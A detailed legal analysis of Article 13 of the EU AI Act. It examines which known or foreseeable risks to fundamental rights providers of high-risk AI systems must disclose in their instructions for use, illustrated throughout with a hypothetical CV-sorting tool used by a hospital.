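# Article 13 of the EU AI Act: which known and foreseeable risks to fundamental rights providers must disclose

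## What Article 13 requires, of whom and from when

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Article 13 is one of its rules for high-risk AI systems, which face the strictest requirements of any systems the Act allows on the market. Providers must supply instructions for use with these systems. The instructions must describe, among other things, the circumstances in which the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. Fundamental rights are those in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, such as the rights to non-discrimination, data protection and an effective remedy.

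Providers do not have to supply these instructions yet. The duty starts on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for others. Both dates come from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

### Which systems, and who answers for them

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes how the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems, the second level, may enter the market only if they meet a list of requirements. The third level covers systems that people must be able to recognise as AI, such as chatbots. The Act does not regulate the rest, which the Commission estimates make up 85% of AI systems, a figure that dates from the preparation of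 the original proposal.

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or the way it is used. Annex I covers a system that is a safety component of a product regulated by listed EU laws, or is itself such a product, if an outside body must also assess the product before sale. AI in robot-assisted surgery is one of the Commission's examples. Annex III covers uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs, rating people's credit and identifying people remotely by their biometric traits. Disputes about fundamental rights will probably arise mostly under Annex III, since product law developed around the risk of physical injury.

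Under Article 6(3), a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk if, under certain conditions, it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. National authorities can ask to see that documentation. Article 13 does not apply to a system exempted in this way, so the provider's first judgment about risks to rights comes before anyone drafts instructions.

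The duty falls on the provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The instructions go to the deployer, the person or body that uses the system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a software firm sells a CV-sorting tool to a hospital, which uses it to shortlist nurses, the firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The nurses are neither, and Article 13 gives them no right to see the instructions. A hospital that built the tool for its own use would be both provider and deployer.

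Under Article 25, the role of provider passes to another company if that company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. The European Parliament and Council have now set out what the original provider must give the new one in that case, including information about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one.

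### The three paragraphs

The European Commission's *Article 13* page reproduces the article as it stood on 27 July 2026. Paragraph 1 requires the system to be designed so that its operation is transparent enough for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The degree of transparency required depends on what the provider and deployer need to meet their other obligations under the same chapter, including the deployer's duty to follow the instructions. Because the duty concerns design, a well-written manual does not satisfy it if nobody can interpret the system's output.

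Paragraph 2 requires the information in the instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also "relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers". The instructions must therefore be written for the hospital's recruitment office rather than for an engineer. When the list of possible circumstances is long, it is hard to make the information both complete and concise, and the paragraph does not rank these two requirements.

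Paragraph 3 lists the contents. The list is a minimum, and some of its items come with a qualifier.

| Point | What the instructions must contain | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Identity and contact details of the provider and of any authorised representative | For the representative, "where applicable" |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None |
| (b)(ii) | Expected accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None |
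| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may lead to risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | None |
| (b)(iv) | Technical features that help to explain an output | "Where applicable" |
| (b)(v) | Performance for specific persons or groups | "When appropriate" |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, and other relevant facts about the data sets used | "When appropriate" |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it properly | "Where applicable" |
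| (c) | Changes that the provider had already planned at the first conformity assessment | "If any" |
| (d) | Human oversight measures | None |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance | None |
| (f) | How to collect, store and interpret the system's logs | "Where relevant" |

A provider may omit performance figures for particular groups if it concludes that they are not appropriate for its system, but it must disclose the information required by points (b)(ii) and (b)(iii), the two points that bear most directly on risk.

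Point (b)(iii), the circumstances clause, covers "any known or foreseeable circumstance" that "may lead to risks to the health and safety or fundamental rights" that Article 9(2) deals with. The circumstance must be related to use of the system "in accordance with its intended purpose or under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse".

Point (b)(ii), the accuracy clause, requires the provider to state "the level of accuracy, including its metrics, robustness and cybersecurity" against which it has tested and validated the system and which deployers can expect. The provider must also state "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact on" that level. The circumstances clause has "known or foreseeable" instead of "known and foreseeable", a difference that could affect how much each clause covers.

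The hospital's tool illustrates the difference between the accuracy clause and the circumstances clause. If the software misreads CVs in an unusual layout, so that its rankings get worse, that falls under the accuracy clause. Now suppose that recruiters under time pressure never open a CV ranked below the top twenty. The tool is as accurate as before, but each of its mistakes can now lose an applicant a job without anyone noticing, so this falls under the circumstances clause. If the unusual layout is common among nurses who trained abroad, the misreading falls under both clauses.

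### Where the contents come from

The circumstances clause refers back to Article 9, which requires the provider to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights that arise when deployers use the system as intended. It then estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, and adds any it finds by monitoring the system after sale. Its measures must remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, mitigate and control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers the information that Article 13 requires, with training where appropriate. The residual risk, which remains after these measures, must be acceptable.

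The instructions draw on work that the provider must do anyway. If a provider's risk file records a danger that its instructions omit, the provider will have trouble arguing that the danger was unknown. A warning also cannot replace a technically feasible design change, because Article 9 requires that change with or without a warning.

### A different duty from Article 50

The Act also uses the word "transparency" for Article 50, which concerns informing the public. People must be told when they are talking to a chatbot, and deepfakes must carry a label. Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026. *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on it shortly before that date. The guidelines cover the duties that help people recognise when they are dealing with AI, not the instructions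 that a provider gives a deployer. One system can fall under both articles. If the hospital used a chatbot to interview and screen applicants, Article 50 would require that applicants be told they were talking to a machine, while the provider would have to tell the hospital under Article 13 when the chatbot's judgments may put applicants' rights at risk.

### The timetable and the 2026 amendment

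Under the original Act, the high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 and to Annex I systems from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. They explained in recital 40 that technical standards, guidance and the establishment of national supervisory authorities had been delayed.

According to the text of the European Parliament and Council, Parliament adopted its position on the change on 16 June 2026, the Council approved it on 29 June, and it was signed on 8 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the press release on the final vote, also places the vote in the June plenary session, with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval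 on 29 June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the implementation timeline from Parliament's research service, gives 29 May as the adoption date, which cannot be right because it precedes both decisions. The change was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for Annex III systems would have begun to apply.

The amendment did not change the wording of Article 13 or Article 9. Its list of changes has no entries between Article 11 and Article 17. The European Commission marks every amended passage in its online text, and it marks none in Article 13.

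The set of systems that the article covers did change. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where products follow their own sectoral law, so Article 13 will not apply directly to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the products that remain in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission must adopt delegated acts (a form of secondary legislation) by 2 August 2027. These may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection of "health, safety or fundamental rights". The "or" leaves some room for argument, but on the more natural reading, product law must give at least equivalent protection to whatever the requirement in question protects. A product law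 that requires warnings about injury but has nothing on discrimination would then displace only part of the circumstances clause.

Systems already on sale are a larger gap. Under the amended Article 111(2), the high-risk rules apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to recital 39, once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit of a given type and model, it may go on selling others with no additional obligations while the design stays the same. A CV-sorting tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain available for years without Article 13 instructions. Software changes often, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

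### Who can say what the duty means

Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret Article 13 with binding force. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the Commission's own guidance as "not binding". National authorities may also publish guidance and advice. Standards bodies can write harmonised standards, which give those who follow them a presumption of compliance but do not determine what the law means.

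The Commission's non-binding guidelines still have some force, because Article 99, as the European Parliament and Council amended it, requires member states to take them into account in their rules on penalties. The Commission will also enforce the Act through its AI Office, which has exclusive competence over most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. If the maker of a large language model turned it into a recruitment tool, for example, the AI Office would decide whether the instructions were adequate, and its decision would bind the company, subject to review by the Court.

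Article 96 obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 13. The European Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists them as guidelines on "the practical application of the high-risk requirements", one of eleven items promised for 2026. The Commission repeats the promise on its Interoperable Europe website. It has published drafts of other items on the list. Its draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were open for comment until 23 July. Its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* announced a template on 16 November for this assessment, which certain deployers must make.

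No draft or final guidelines on the requirements themselves had been found by early December 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a round-up for the Future of Life Institute dated 24 November, covers the draft template but mentions no such guidelines. They may still appear before the year ends. The European Parliament and Council set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on the overlap with product law, but set none for guidelines on the requirements. Recital 40 adds only that supporting measures should be in place "in due time".

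## "Known or foreseeable" and "known and foreseeable": what the wording means

Until the Commission's guidelines appear, anyone drafting instructions for use has to work from the words of the Act. On what a provider must know or foresee, those words vary. Two clauses of Article 13, one point of Article 9 and one recital deal with the matter, and between them they use three different formulas. (A recital is one of the numbered paragraphs before the articles, in which the lawmakers give their reasons.)

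| Passage | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances clause | "any known or foreseeable circumstance" | "toutes circonstances connues ou prévisibles" |
| Accuracy clause | "any known and foreseeable circumstances" | "toutes circonstances connues et prévisibles" |
| Recital 72 | "possible known and foreseeable circumstances" | "les éventuelles circonstances connues et prévisibles" |
| Article 9(2)(a) | "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" | "des risques connus et raisonnablement prévisibles" |

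The English text of the two clauses comes from the European Commission's consolidated version, and that of the recital comes from *Recital 72*, a reproduction by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The French text comes from the Official Journal (European Union, 2024). The passages differ in their conjunction, their use of "reasonably" and their noun, since Article 9 concerns risks and the others concern circumstances.

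### What "and" joins

In English, "and" can link two adjectives in two ways. A "long and difficult exam" is both long and difficult, but "current and former employees" are two groups of people. If the accuracy clause uses "and" in the first way, the provider must disclose only circumstances that are both known and foreseeable. If it uses "and" in the second way, the provider must disclose any circumstance that is either known or foreseeable.

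The argument for the narrow duty is that "known and foreseeable" requires both properties. Adjectives joined by "and" ordinarily both apply to the noun. The next point in the same list uses "or", under which either property is enough, and lawyers presume that lawmakers who change a word intend a different meaning.

The argument for the wide duty starts from the plural noun, which allows "and" to join two groups. The duty exists to tell deployers what may make a system less accurate, and they need that information whether the provider already knows of it or could have found out. Since the wording can be read in a way that serves this purpose, it should be.

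Two defects in the hospital's CV-sorting tool can test these arguments. The first is that the software drops the last page of every CV exported from one phone app. Nobody could have predicted this, but the provider's support staff discover it some months after launch. The second is that the tool ranks nurses returning from parental leave too low, because it learned from past hires whose careers were mostly unbroken. Anyone who thought about it would expect this, but the provider never tested for it and nobody has noticed.

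If "and" means that a risk must be both known and foreseeable, the provider need not disclose either defect, because it could not have foreseen the problem with the phone app and does not know about the problem with parental leave. If "and" joins two groups, known risks and foreseeable risks, the provider must disclose both defects.

A defender of the narrow reading could reply that the phone app's fault is both known and foreseeable, because a provider that knows of the fault can foresee that it will recur. This is sensible, but it makes every lasting circumstance that the provider knows of foreseeable. The accuracy clause would then cover exactly what the provider knows, and deleting "foreseeable" would change nothing. Courts are reluctant to read a law in a way that makes a word redundant. The parental-leave defect would also remain outside the duty, and the provider could keep it outside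 by never testing.

Article 9(2)(a) is harder still to reconcile with the narrow reading. It requires the provider to identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks". If those were only risks the provider already knew about, the provider would have nothing left to identify. The second "the" in the English text also suggests a second group of risks. Article 9 supplies most of the material for the instructions, so it would be odd if "and" worked differently in Article 13.

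Grammar may explain why neighbouring points of Article 13 switch from "and" to "or". The accuracy clause has a plural noun, so "known and foreseeable" can describe two groups of circumstances, the known ones and the foreseeable ones. The circumstances clause has a singular noun, and "any known and foreseeable circumstance" would have required a circumstance to be both, so the singular needed "or". The French text weakens this explanation somewhat, because it has the plural "circonstances" in both clauses and still switches from "et" to "ou". However, a translator working closely from an English draft could have produced the same result.

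Recital 72 is better evidence because it describes the same subject as the circumstances clause but uses "and" instead of "or". Lawmakers who thought the conjunction changed the scope of the duty would probably not have swapped it when explaining the duty. The wide reading is therefore better in every passage that has "and".

The reading of "and" makes little difference for fundamental rights, because the circumstances clause has "or". That clause covers the phone app and the parental-leave problem on either reading, provided that each may lead to a risk to someone's rights. ("Or" plainly includes circumstances that are both known and foreseeable.) The narrow reading would help a provider only with a circumstance that lowers accuracy but doesn't threaten anyone's health, safety or rights. Few defects in a high-risk system are that harmless, though an exam-scoring system that becomes erratic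 on practice papers, where the marks don't count, might be an example.

### How the Court would approach the texts

The Court of Justice has not yet interpreted Article 13, but its general methods are well established.

The Act exists in 24 official languages. Since *CILFIT* (1982), the Court has treated all language versions of an EU law as equally authentic, so nobody can rely on the English alone. If the versions diverge, the Court looks to the law's purpose and general scheme, as it did in *Bouchereau* (1977).

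The French and German versions use the same conjunctions as the English. The German text of the Council of the European Union (2024) has "und" (and) in the accuracy clause and "oder" (or) in the circumstances clause. It has "vernünftigerweise" (reasonably) before the foreseeable risks in Article 9(2)(a), but not before the foreseeable circumstances in either clause. The wording is the same in the German edition of the Official Journal. A provider therefore cannot dismiss the "or", or the absence of "reasonably", as an error in one translation. The other 21 language versions are equally authoritative, and if one of them differed, the Act's purpose would matter more in interpreting the wording.

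The German text also helps with an ambiguity in the circumstances clause, which mentions risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and then ends with the words "referred to in Article 9(2)". In English, those words could describe the risks or the rights. The French "visés" agrees grammatically with either noun. The German "zu den in Artikel 9 Absatz 2 genannten Risiken" can only mean the risks referred to in Article 9(2). One language version is not decisive on its own, but all three allow this reading, so it is the likely one.

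A provider cannot use the "and" in recital 72 to limit the circumstances clause to circumstances that are both known and foreseeable, even if that were the right reading of the recital. In *Nilsson* (1998), the Court held that the preamble to an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify a departure from the law's actual provisions. A recital can help a court choose between meanings that the article allows, but "known or foreseeable" cannot mean "both known and foreseeable".

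The Court also gives great weight to purpose. Article 1, reproduced in AGORA's *EU AI Act* (2024), aims at a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights, together with "supporting innovation". Under Recital 72, the specific purpose of the instructions is to help deployers choose a suitable system, use it correctly and make informed decisions. A hospital deciding whether to buy the CV tool needs to know about the parental-leave problem, whether the provider found it in a test or merely could have.

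Finally, the Court reads EU laws in conformity with the Charter as far as their wording permits. In the introduction to *Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Rights* (Raue, von Ungern-Sternberg and colleagues, 2025), Antje von Ungern-Sternberg argues that this principle holds "all the more" for the AI Act because the Act refers to fundamental rights so often. Her list of those references includes the circumstances clause. On this approach, if the clause can be read in two ways and one reading would leave a foreseeable cause of discrimination undisclosed, a court should choose the other.

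The principle cannot justify a reading that the wording does not allow, and the Charter also protects the freedom to conduct a business, on which providers can rely. Von Ungern-Sternberg also warns that some obligations in the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, have turned out too broad, either as written or as interpreted. The Charter is therefore a stronger reason to resolve real doubts about the clause in favour of the people affected than to give every open-ended word its widest possible meaning.

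### Circumstance, limitation, risk and harm

The provider has to disclose a "circumstance", a word the Act does not define. Article 3, the list of definitions, does not define "limitation" or "harm" either, but it defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Most of the remaining meaning comes from the ordinary sense of the words and their place in Article 13.

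A limitation is a property of the system, however it is used. For example, the CV tool reads two-column CVs badly whether or not a hospital buys it. A circumstance is a condition under which people use the system, such as an applicant pool in which many nurses who trained abroad send two-column CVs. The risk is the chance that the tool will rank those nurses too low, combined with how serious that would be for them. The harm occurs when a qualified nurse misses out on a job she would otherwise have got.

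The boundary between a limitation and a circumstance is not sharp. Article 13 places both clauses under the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", so the drafters seem to have seen the circumstances as part of describing the system's limits. A provider will often have to describe both to be understood. For example, if a provider says only that its system "reads two-column CVs less accurately", the recruitment office has to work out whom this affects. The provider can make this clear by adding that "candidates who trained in certain countries often use this layout".

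Harm need not be physical. Schönherr's *AI-Act Draft* (2024), a law firm's copy of the near-final text of January 2024, contains a recital under which harm may be "material or immaterial, including physical, psychological, societal or economic". The passage became recital 5 of the Act. Being denied a job because of one's origin fits that description.

In draft guidance on a different duty, the reporting of serious incidents, the European Commission (2025) mentions the term "AI hazard" for an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. This is close to a circumstance, although a circumstance can also be a standing condition, such as an understaffed office. The draft describes a malfunction as a function that does not perform as intended, or a system that fails to maintain the performance stated in its technical documentation. A circumstance does not require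 a malfunction. The hurried recruiters who ignore every CV below the top twenty put applicants' rights at risk even though the tool performs as documented.

The words "may lead to" cover any circumstance that could produce a risk, and a risk is itself only a possibility of harm. The provider therefore cannot wait for evidence that someone has been harmed, or probably will be, before describing the circumstance. The French "susceptibles d'entraîner" and the German "führen können" also refer to what a circumstance can cause. The definition of a serious incident is much more demanding, because it requires an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" a listed result, such as the infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. If a provider could have foreseen a circumstance before such an incident, describing it only afterwards is too late.

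Read literally, "may lead to" would cover almost anything, since nearly every feature of a busy workplace could contribute to some risk. The limits have to come from the rest of the article, which requires a link with intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and requires information to be concise and relevant. Article 9(2) must also cover the risk, and Article 9(3) narrows that group further. A provider can probably omit the general observation that tired people make mistakes, but it should disclose that its own ranking screen encourages tired people to stop at the twentieth name.

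### What deployers do

Recital 72 names "deployer action that may influence system behaviour and performance" as one kind of circumstance. The two clauses of Article 13 don't contain this phrase, but "related to the use of the high-risk AI system" clearly covers it, so the recital illustrates the article without broadening it.

The example means that a provider cannot leave out a risk because it arises from a customer's choice of settings. Suppose the CV tool lets a hospital add its own criteria, and a manager adds "no gaps in employment". The rankings then work against people who have taken time off because they were ill or caring for children. The hospital is responsible for that choice, but the provider must still describe what may follow from it, because the possibility of making it is a foreseeable circumstance related to use.

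The recital refers to actions that change how the system behaves. The recruiters who stop at the twentieth name change nothing in the software, so the example does not cover them. The clause still does, because the recital introduces deployer action with the word "including" and the article requires only a connection with use.

### The missing "reasonably"

Article 9(2)(a) limits the provider's analysis to risks that are known or "reasonably" foreseeable. The circumstances clause uses "foreseeable" without "reasonably". If that omission is deliberate, a provider might have to disclose circumstances too remote for it to have had to analyse under Article 9.

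The European Commission's original proposal for the Act, *Vorschlag für eine Verordnung des Europäischen Parlaments und des Rates* (21 April 2021), already had "known or foreseeable" in the circumstances clause and "known and foreseeable" in the accuracy clause. Its version of Article 9 required the analysis of "known and foreseeable risks". The final Act added "reasonably" to the Article 9 phrase but not to "known or foreseeable" in the circumstances clause. It also added the reference to Article 9(2) at the end of that clause. The recital's phrase about circumstances was new too, since the corresponding 2021 recital mentioned only possible risks to fundamental rights and discrimination.

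The absence of "reasonably" before "foreseeable" in the circumstances clause supports a respectable argument for a wider duty. Lawmakers added the word to the risks in Article 9(2)(a), and the circumstances clause itself uses it later, in "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so they evidently knew how to limit foresight when they wanted to. There is also a practical reason to make disclosure wider than analysis. Adding a sentence to the instructions takes much less work than estimating a risk and designing it away, so it would be rational to require the sentence in more cases.

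However, the drafting history may show only that nobody harmonised the two articles. In the 2021 proposal, both referred to "reasonably foreseeable misuse", but neither used "reasonably" to qualify the foreseeable risks or circumstances. Nothing in the proposal therefore indicated that the circumstances in Article 13 should cover more than the risks in Article 9. When lawmakers later revised the Article 13 clause, they tied it more closely to Article 9. Tobias Mahler argues, in a volume edited by Raue and colleagues, that the Act treats risk through a patchwork of legislative strategies, some of them inconsistent with each other. If he is right, small differences in wording are weak evidence that lawmakers intended a difference in meaning.

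The Act also uses "foreseeable" without "reasonably" in other places, where it clearly doesn't demand unlimited foresight. Under Recital 72, providers should consider the "foreseeable knowledge" of their target deployers, meaning the knowledge one would expect them to have. The French text of Article 9(5) ​has "contexte prévisible" where the English has "presumable context". In Recital 93, lawmakers also accepted that deployers may identify significant risks that nobody foresaw during development, because deployers know the setting and the people affected better. They would have had no reason to include this if they expected providers to foresee everything.

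The reference to Article 9(2) gives the narrower view limited further support. If the clause covers only Article 9(2) risks, the reference appears to bring in the word "reasonably". But only point (a) of that paragraph requires the risks themselves to be reasonably foreseeable. Point (b) concerns risks that may emerge in intended use or in misuse that is reasonably foreseeable, and point (c) concerns risks that monitoring reveals after sale. Arguably, point (b) covers only the evaluation of risks already identified under point (a), but the text does not make this explicit.

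The narrower view is more persuasive. No provider could list every circumstance that somebody could conceivably foresee, and a list that tried to would be neither concise nor of much use to a recruitment office. A court would probably read some standard of reasonableness into "foreseeable", but it is unclear how much knowledge and effort that standard would require of providers.

The difference in nouns still has an effect. A provider can often foresee an ordinary circumstance with little thought, but foreseeing the resulting risk to a right takes more. For instance, a provider can easily foresee that two hospitals might merge and leave half as many recruiters to handle the same number of applications. If its risk file mentions this possibility but dismisses it as far-fetched, the provider can hardly argue afterwards that the circumstance was unforeseeable. It would have to argue that the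 risk to applicants fell outside Article 9(2), which is harder to show once overworked recruiters have begun to rely on the ranking alone.

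## How much a provider is expected to foresee

If a court interprets "foreseeable" as "reasonably foreseeable", it still has to decide whose knowledge and effort set the standard. A provider's own staff, a capable competitor and a university researcher might each foresee different problems with the same tool. The Act does not expressly state which of them to use.

### Four possible standards

The lightest standard is actual knowledge, under which a provider discloses only what its own people know. The maker of the hospital's CV-sorting tool would have to disclose the page that goes missing from some CVs only if someone at the firm, such as its support staff, had noticed the problem.

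An inquiry standard also covers what the provider would have known if it had looked. Suppose three hospitals have emailed the provider to complain that its tool ranks part-time nurses too low, but nobody has read the emails. The provider does not know about the problem, but it would have learned of it by spending ten minutes reading them.

A competent-provider standard covers the risks a capable firm in the same business would predict, including any it could work out from how the system was built. Such a firm would expect the parental-leave problem, for example, even before a test or complaint confirmed it.

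An accessible-science standard is the strictest. The provider would be responsible for any risk that the most advanced research of the time could have shown, as long as the provider could have obtained that research. Suppose one laboratory had found that the tool's method of splitting words into fragments garbles surnames from a particular language. The provider would have to disclose this problem even if nobody in the recruitment software business had heard of the finding.

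### What the Act supports

Actual knowledge is the easiest standard to reject, because it would make the words "or foreseeable" in the circumstances clause redundant. Lawmakers have also expressly limited a disclosure duty to actual knowledge elsewhere. Article 25(2), as amended by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the original provider to tell its successor only about "known" limitations. The amended provision came two years after Article 13 and concerns a different relationship, so the contrast is only supporting evidence.

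The provider's other duties firmly support the inquiry standard. In the 2024 text that AGORA reproduces, Article 9 requires providers to test their systems, and Article 10 requires them to examine their data for biases likely to affect fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. A provider can hardly call a risk unforeseeable if a required test would have revealed it. But inquiry alone is too narrow, since a provider can foresee the parental-leave problem by thinking about its training data, even if it has found no evidence of the problem.

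The competent-provider standard fits the text best. "Reasonably foreseeable", the phrase in Article 9, ordinarily refers to what a reasonable person would expect, regardless of what the particular person had in mind. Article 8 adds that systems must meet the requirements in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is also knowledge the field shares. The new ban on AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent uses a similar test. For systems not intended for that purpose, one condition of the ban is that the system's "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a reasonably foreseeable outcome. Any capable engineer could assess these features.

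The competent-provider standard is the better reading, although no court has yet ruled on the point. It includes the inquiry standard, because a competent provider runs tests and reads its complaints. The accessible-science standard has some support in the Act's aim of a high level of protection and in the absence of "reasonably" from the circumstances clause. However, a result from a single laboratory is accessible but not yet "generally acknowledged", and a provider would have to read a large and fast-growing literature in full to be sure of complying.

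### Medical devices

Older product law uses similar wording. It does not determine what the AI Act means, but it shows how such a duty can work. Annex I of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to identify and analyse the "known and foreseeable hazards" of each device. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, also refers to known and foreseeable hazards. It requires manufacturers to look for them in both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, when the device works normally and when it has a fault.

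A hazard is a potential source of harm, so it is closer to a "circumstance" in Article 13 than to a "risk". Article 9 of the AI Act also follows much the same steps as the medical device rules. A manufacturer of infusion pumps analyses how a pump could overdose somebody before this ever happens. By analogy, a provider must analyse failures that have not yet occurred.

The comparison with device makers is weaker for fundamental rights. Device makers can draw on decades of records about leaks, shocks and dosing errors, while makers of recruitment software have no comparable record of how a ranking can disadvantage people. A competent provider may therefore foresee less about discrimination than a competent device maker does about injury. The gap should narrow as research and experience accumulate.

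### The Court's ruling on scientific knowledge

The closest thing in EU law to the accessible-science standard comes from the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997), case C-300/95. It concerned the 1985 directive on defective products, which makes a producer liable for damage even if it was not at fault. The producer can escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the time it put the product into circulation could not have revealed the defect.

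The United Kingdom worded this defence differently in its own law, under which courts were to consider whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission objected that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's standard precautions.

The Court held that the knowledge relevant to the defence includes "the most advanced level of such knowledge" and does not depend on the practices of the producer's industry. The standard is objective, so the law presumes that the producer was informed, whatever it actually knew. But the knowledge must have been accessible at the time. The Commission still lost the case because it had not shown that British courts would apply their law in a way that conflicted with the directive.

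The Court left open how accessible the knowledge had to be. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had contrasted two pieces of research, according to Hogan Lovells' *The development risks defence*. An American university publishes one in an international English-language journal, and an academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese, in a local journal that does not circulate outside the region. Hogan Lovells also point out that digital search was in its infancy in 1997. Online databases and machine translation have since made much more research accessible, which anyone applying the ruling today would have to take into account.

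The analogy has an important limit. The 1985 defence determines who pays for damage that has already happened, and it can be fair to make a producer pay even if it did nothing wrong. Article 13 sets out what a firm must do beforehand to avoid a fine, so there is more reason to ask what the firm could realistically have done. A producer also has to prove the 1985 defence, whereas an authority that wanted to fine a provider would ordinarily have to prove the infringement.

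Even so, part of the Court's reasoning applies well here. A provider should not be able to use its own ignorance or its industry's low standards as an excuse. Age bias in recruitment software would still be foreseeable even if no maker tested for it. A competent provider is one that does the job properly, which in a young industry may mean doing it better than the average firm.

### Reasonableness and residual risk

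Fabian Teichmann, a researcher at the London School of Economics, tries to combine these ideas into one framework in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. He argues that foreseeability depends on what a reasonable provider with a current understanding of human behaviour and the setting ought to predict. Under this test, the developer is responsible for researching how people will use the system and how it is likely to fail. He compares the test with negligence, except that the Act applies before anyone has suffered harm. He develops the test mainly for misuse, but it does not depend on the use being improper.

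The second part of his framework is proportionality, which means that more severe risks call for stronger measures. Teichmann borrows the ALARP principle from safety engineering to decide when a provider has done enough. It requires a risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the provider must keep reducing it until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. For example, the provider must make a small software change that prevents a serious failure, but does not have to rebuild the whole system to remove a marginal risk.

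Article 9 requires the residual risk to be acceptable. The Act sets no numerical limit for bias or loss of privacy, so Teichmann argues that providers should explain why the remaining risk is minor, or why safeguards and benefits outweigh it. He thinks bias amounting to systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable. He also expects the standard to become stricter over time. If developers find a way to remove a bias that nobody can remove today, a provider that leaves it in place can no longer call it acceptable.

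Teichmann's account of foreseeability is persuasive and close to the competent-provider standard. His use of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") is more doubtful, because Article 9(5) requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible", which is stricter and does not mention cost. Article 9(3) partly supports his reading, because it confines the whole article to risks that a provider may "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or adequate technical information. A provider that rejected a feasible fix because of its price would still be taking a legal risk.

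For Article 13, the cost of a fix matters much less. A provider may have a good reason not to rebuild its CV tool, but that reason rarely justifies leaving a warning out of the instructions. The circumstances clause also has no exception for acceptable risks. If the provider decides that a small remaining bias against part-time nurses is acceptable, it still needs to tell the hospital, because the hospital may disagree or be able to reduce the risk by checking those applications by hand.

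### Where a provider can look

A competent provider has several places to look for trouble, and the Act is much more explicit about some of them than others.

| Source | What it can reveal | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Errors, including errors that fall mainly on one group | Tests before sale, against metrics and thresholds that the provider has set in advance |
| The system's own data | Biases and gaps that the system may reproduce | An examination for possible biases and relevant gaps |
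| Suppliers of models and components | Limits that the provider cannot see from outside | A written agreement on the information the provider needs |
| Research literature | Weaknesses in similar models | No express search, but regard for the state of the art |
| Incident databases | Harm that similar systems have caused elsewhere | No express search |
| Complaints and deployers | Problems that appear only in real use | Active and systematic collection of relevant data after sale |
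| Affected groups | Harm that deployers do not notice | No consultation, but attention to children and other vulnerable groups |

Testing for bias can require sensitive information. To find out whether a tool ranks disabled applicants too low, for instance, a provider may need to know which applicants are disabled, but data protection law restricts the use of health data. The new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Other data, including synthetic data, must be inadequate, and the provider must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias. A provider can therefore no longer always argue that data protection law prevented it from testing.

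Suppliers matter more as firms build products on models other companies have trained. Article 25(4) requires the provider and its supplier to specify in writing the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If a supplier knows that its language model gives low scores to non-native English, the maker of the CV tool should have asked about it.

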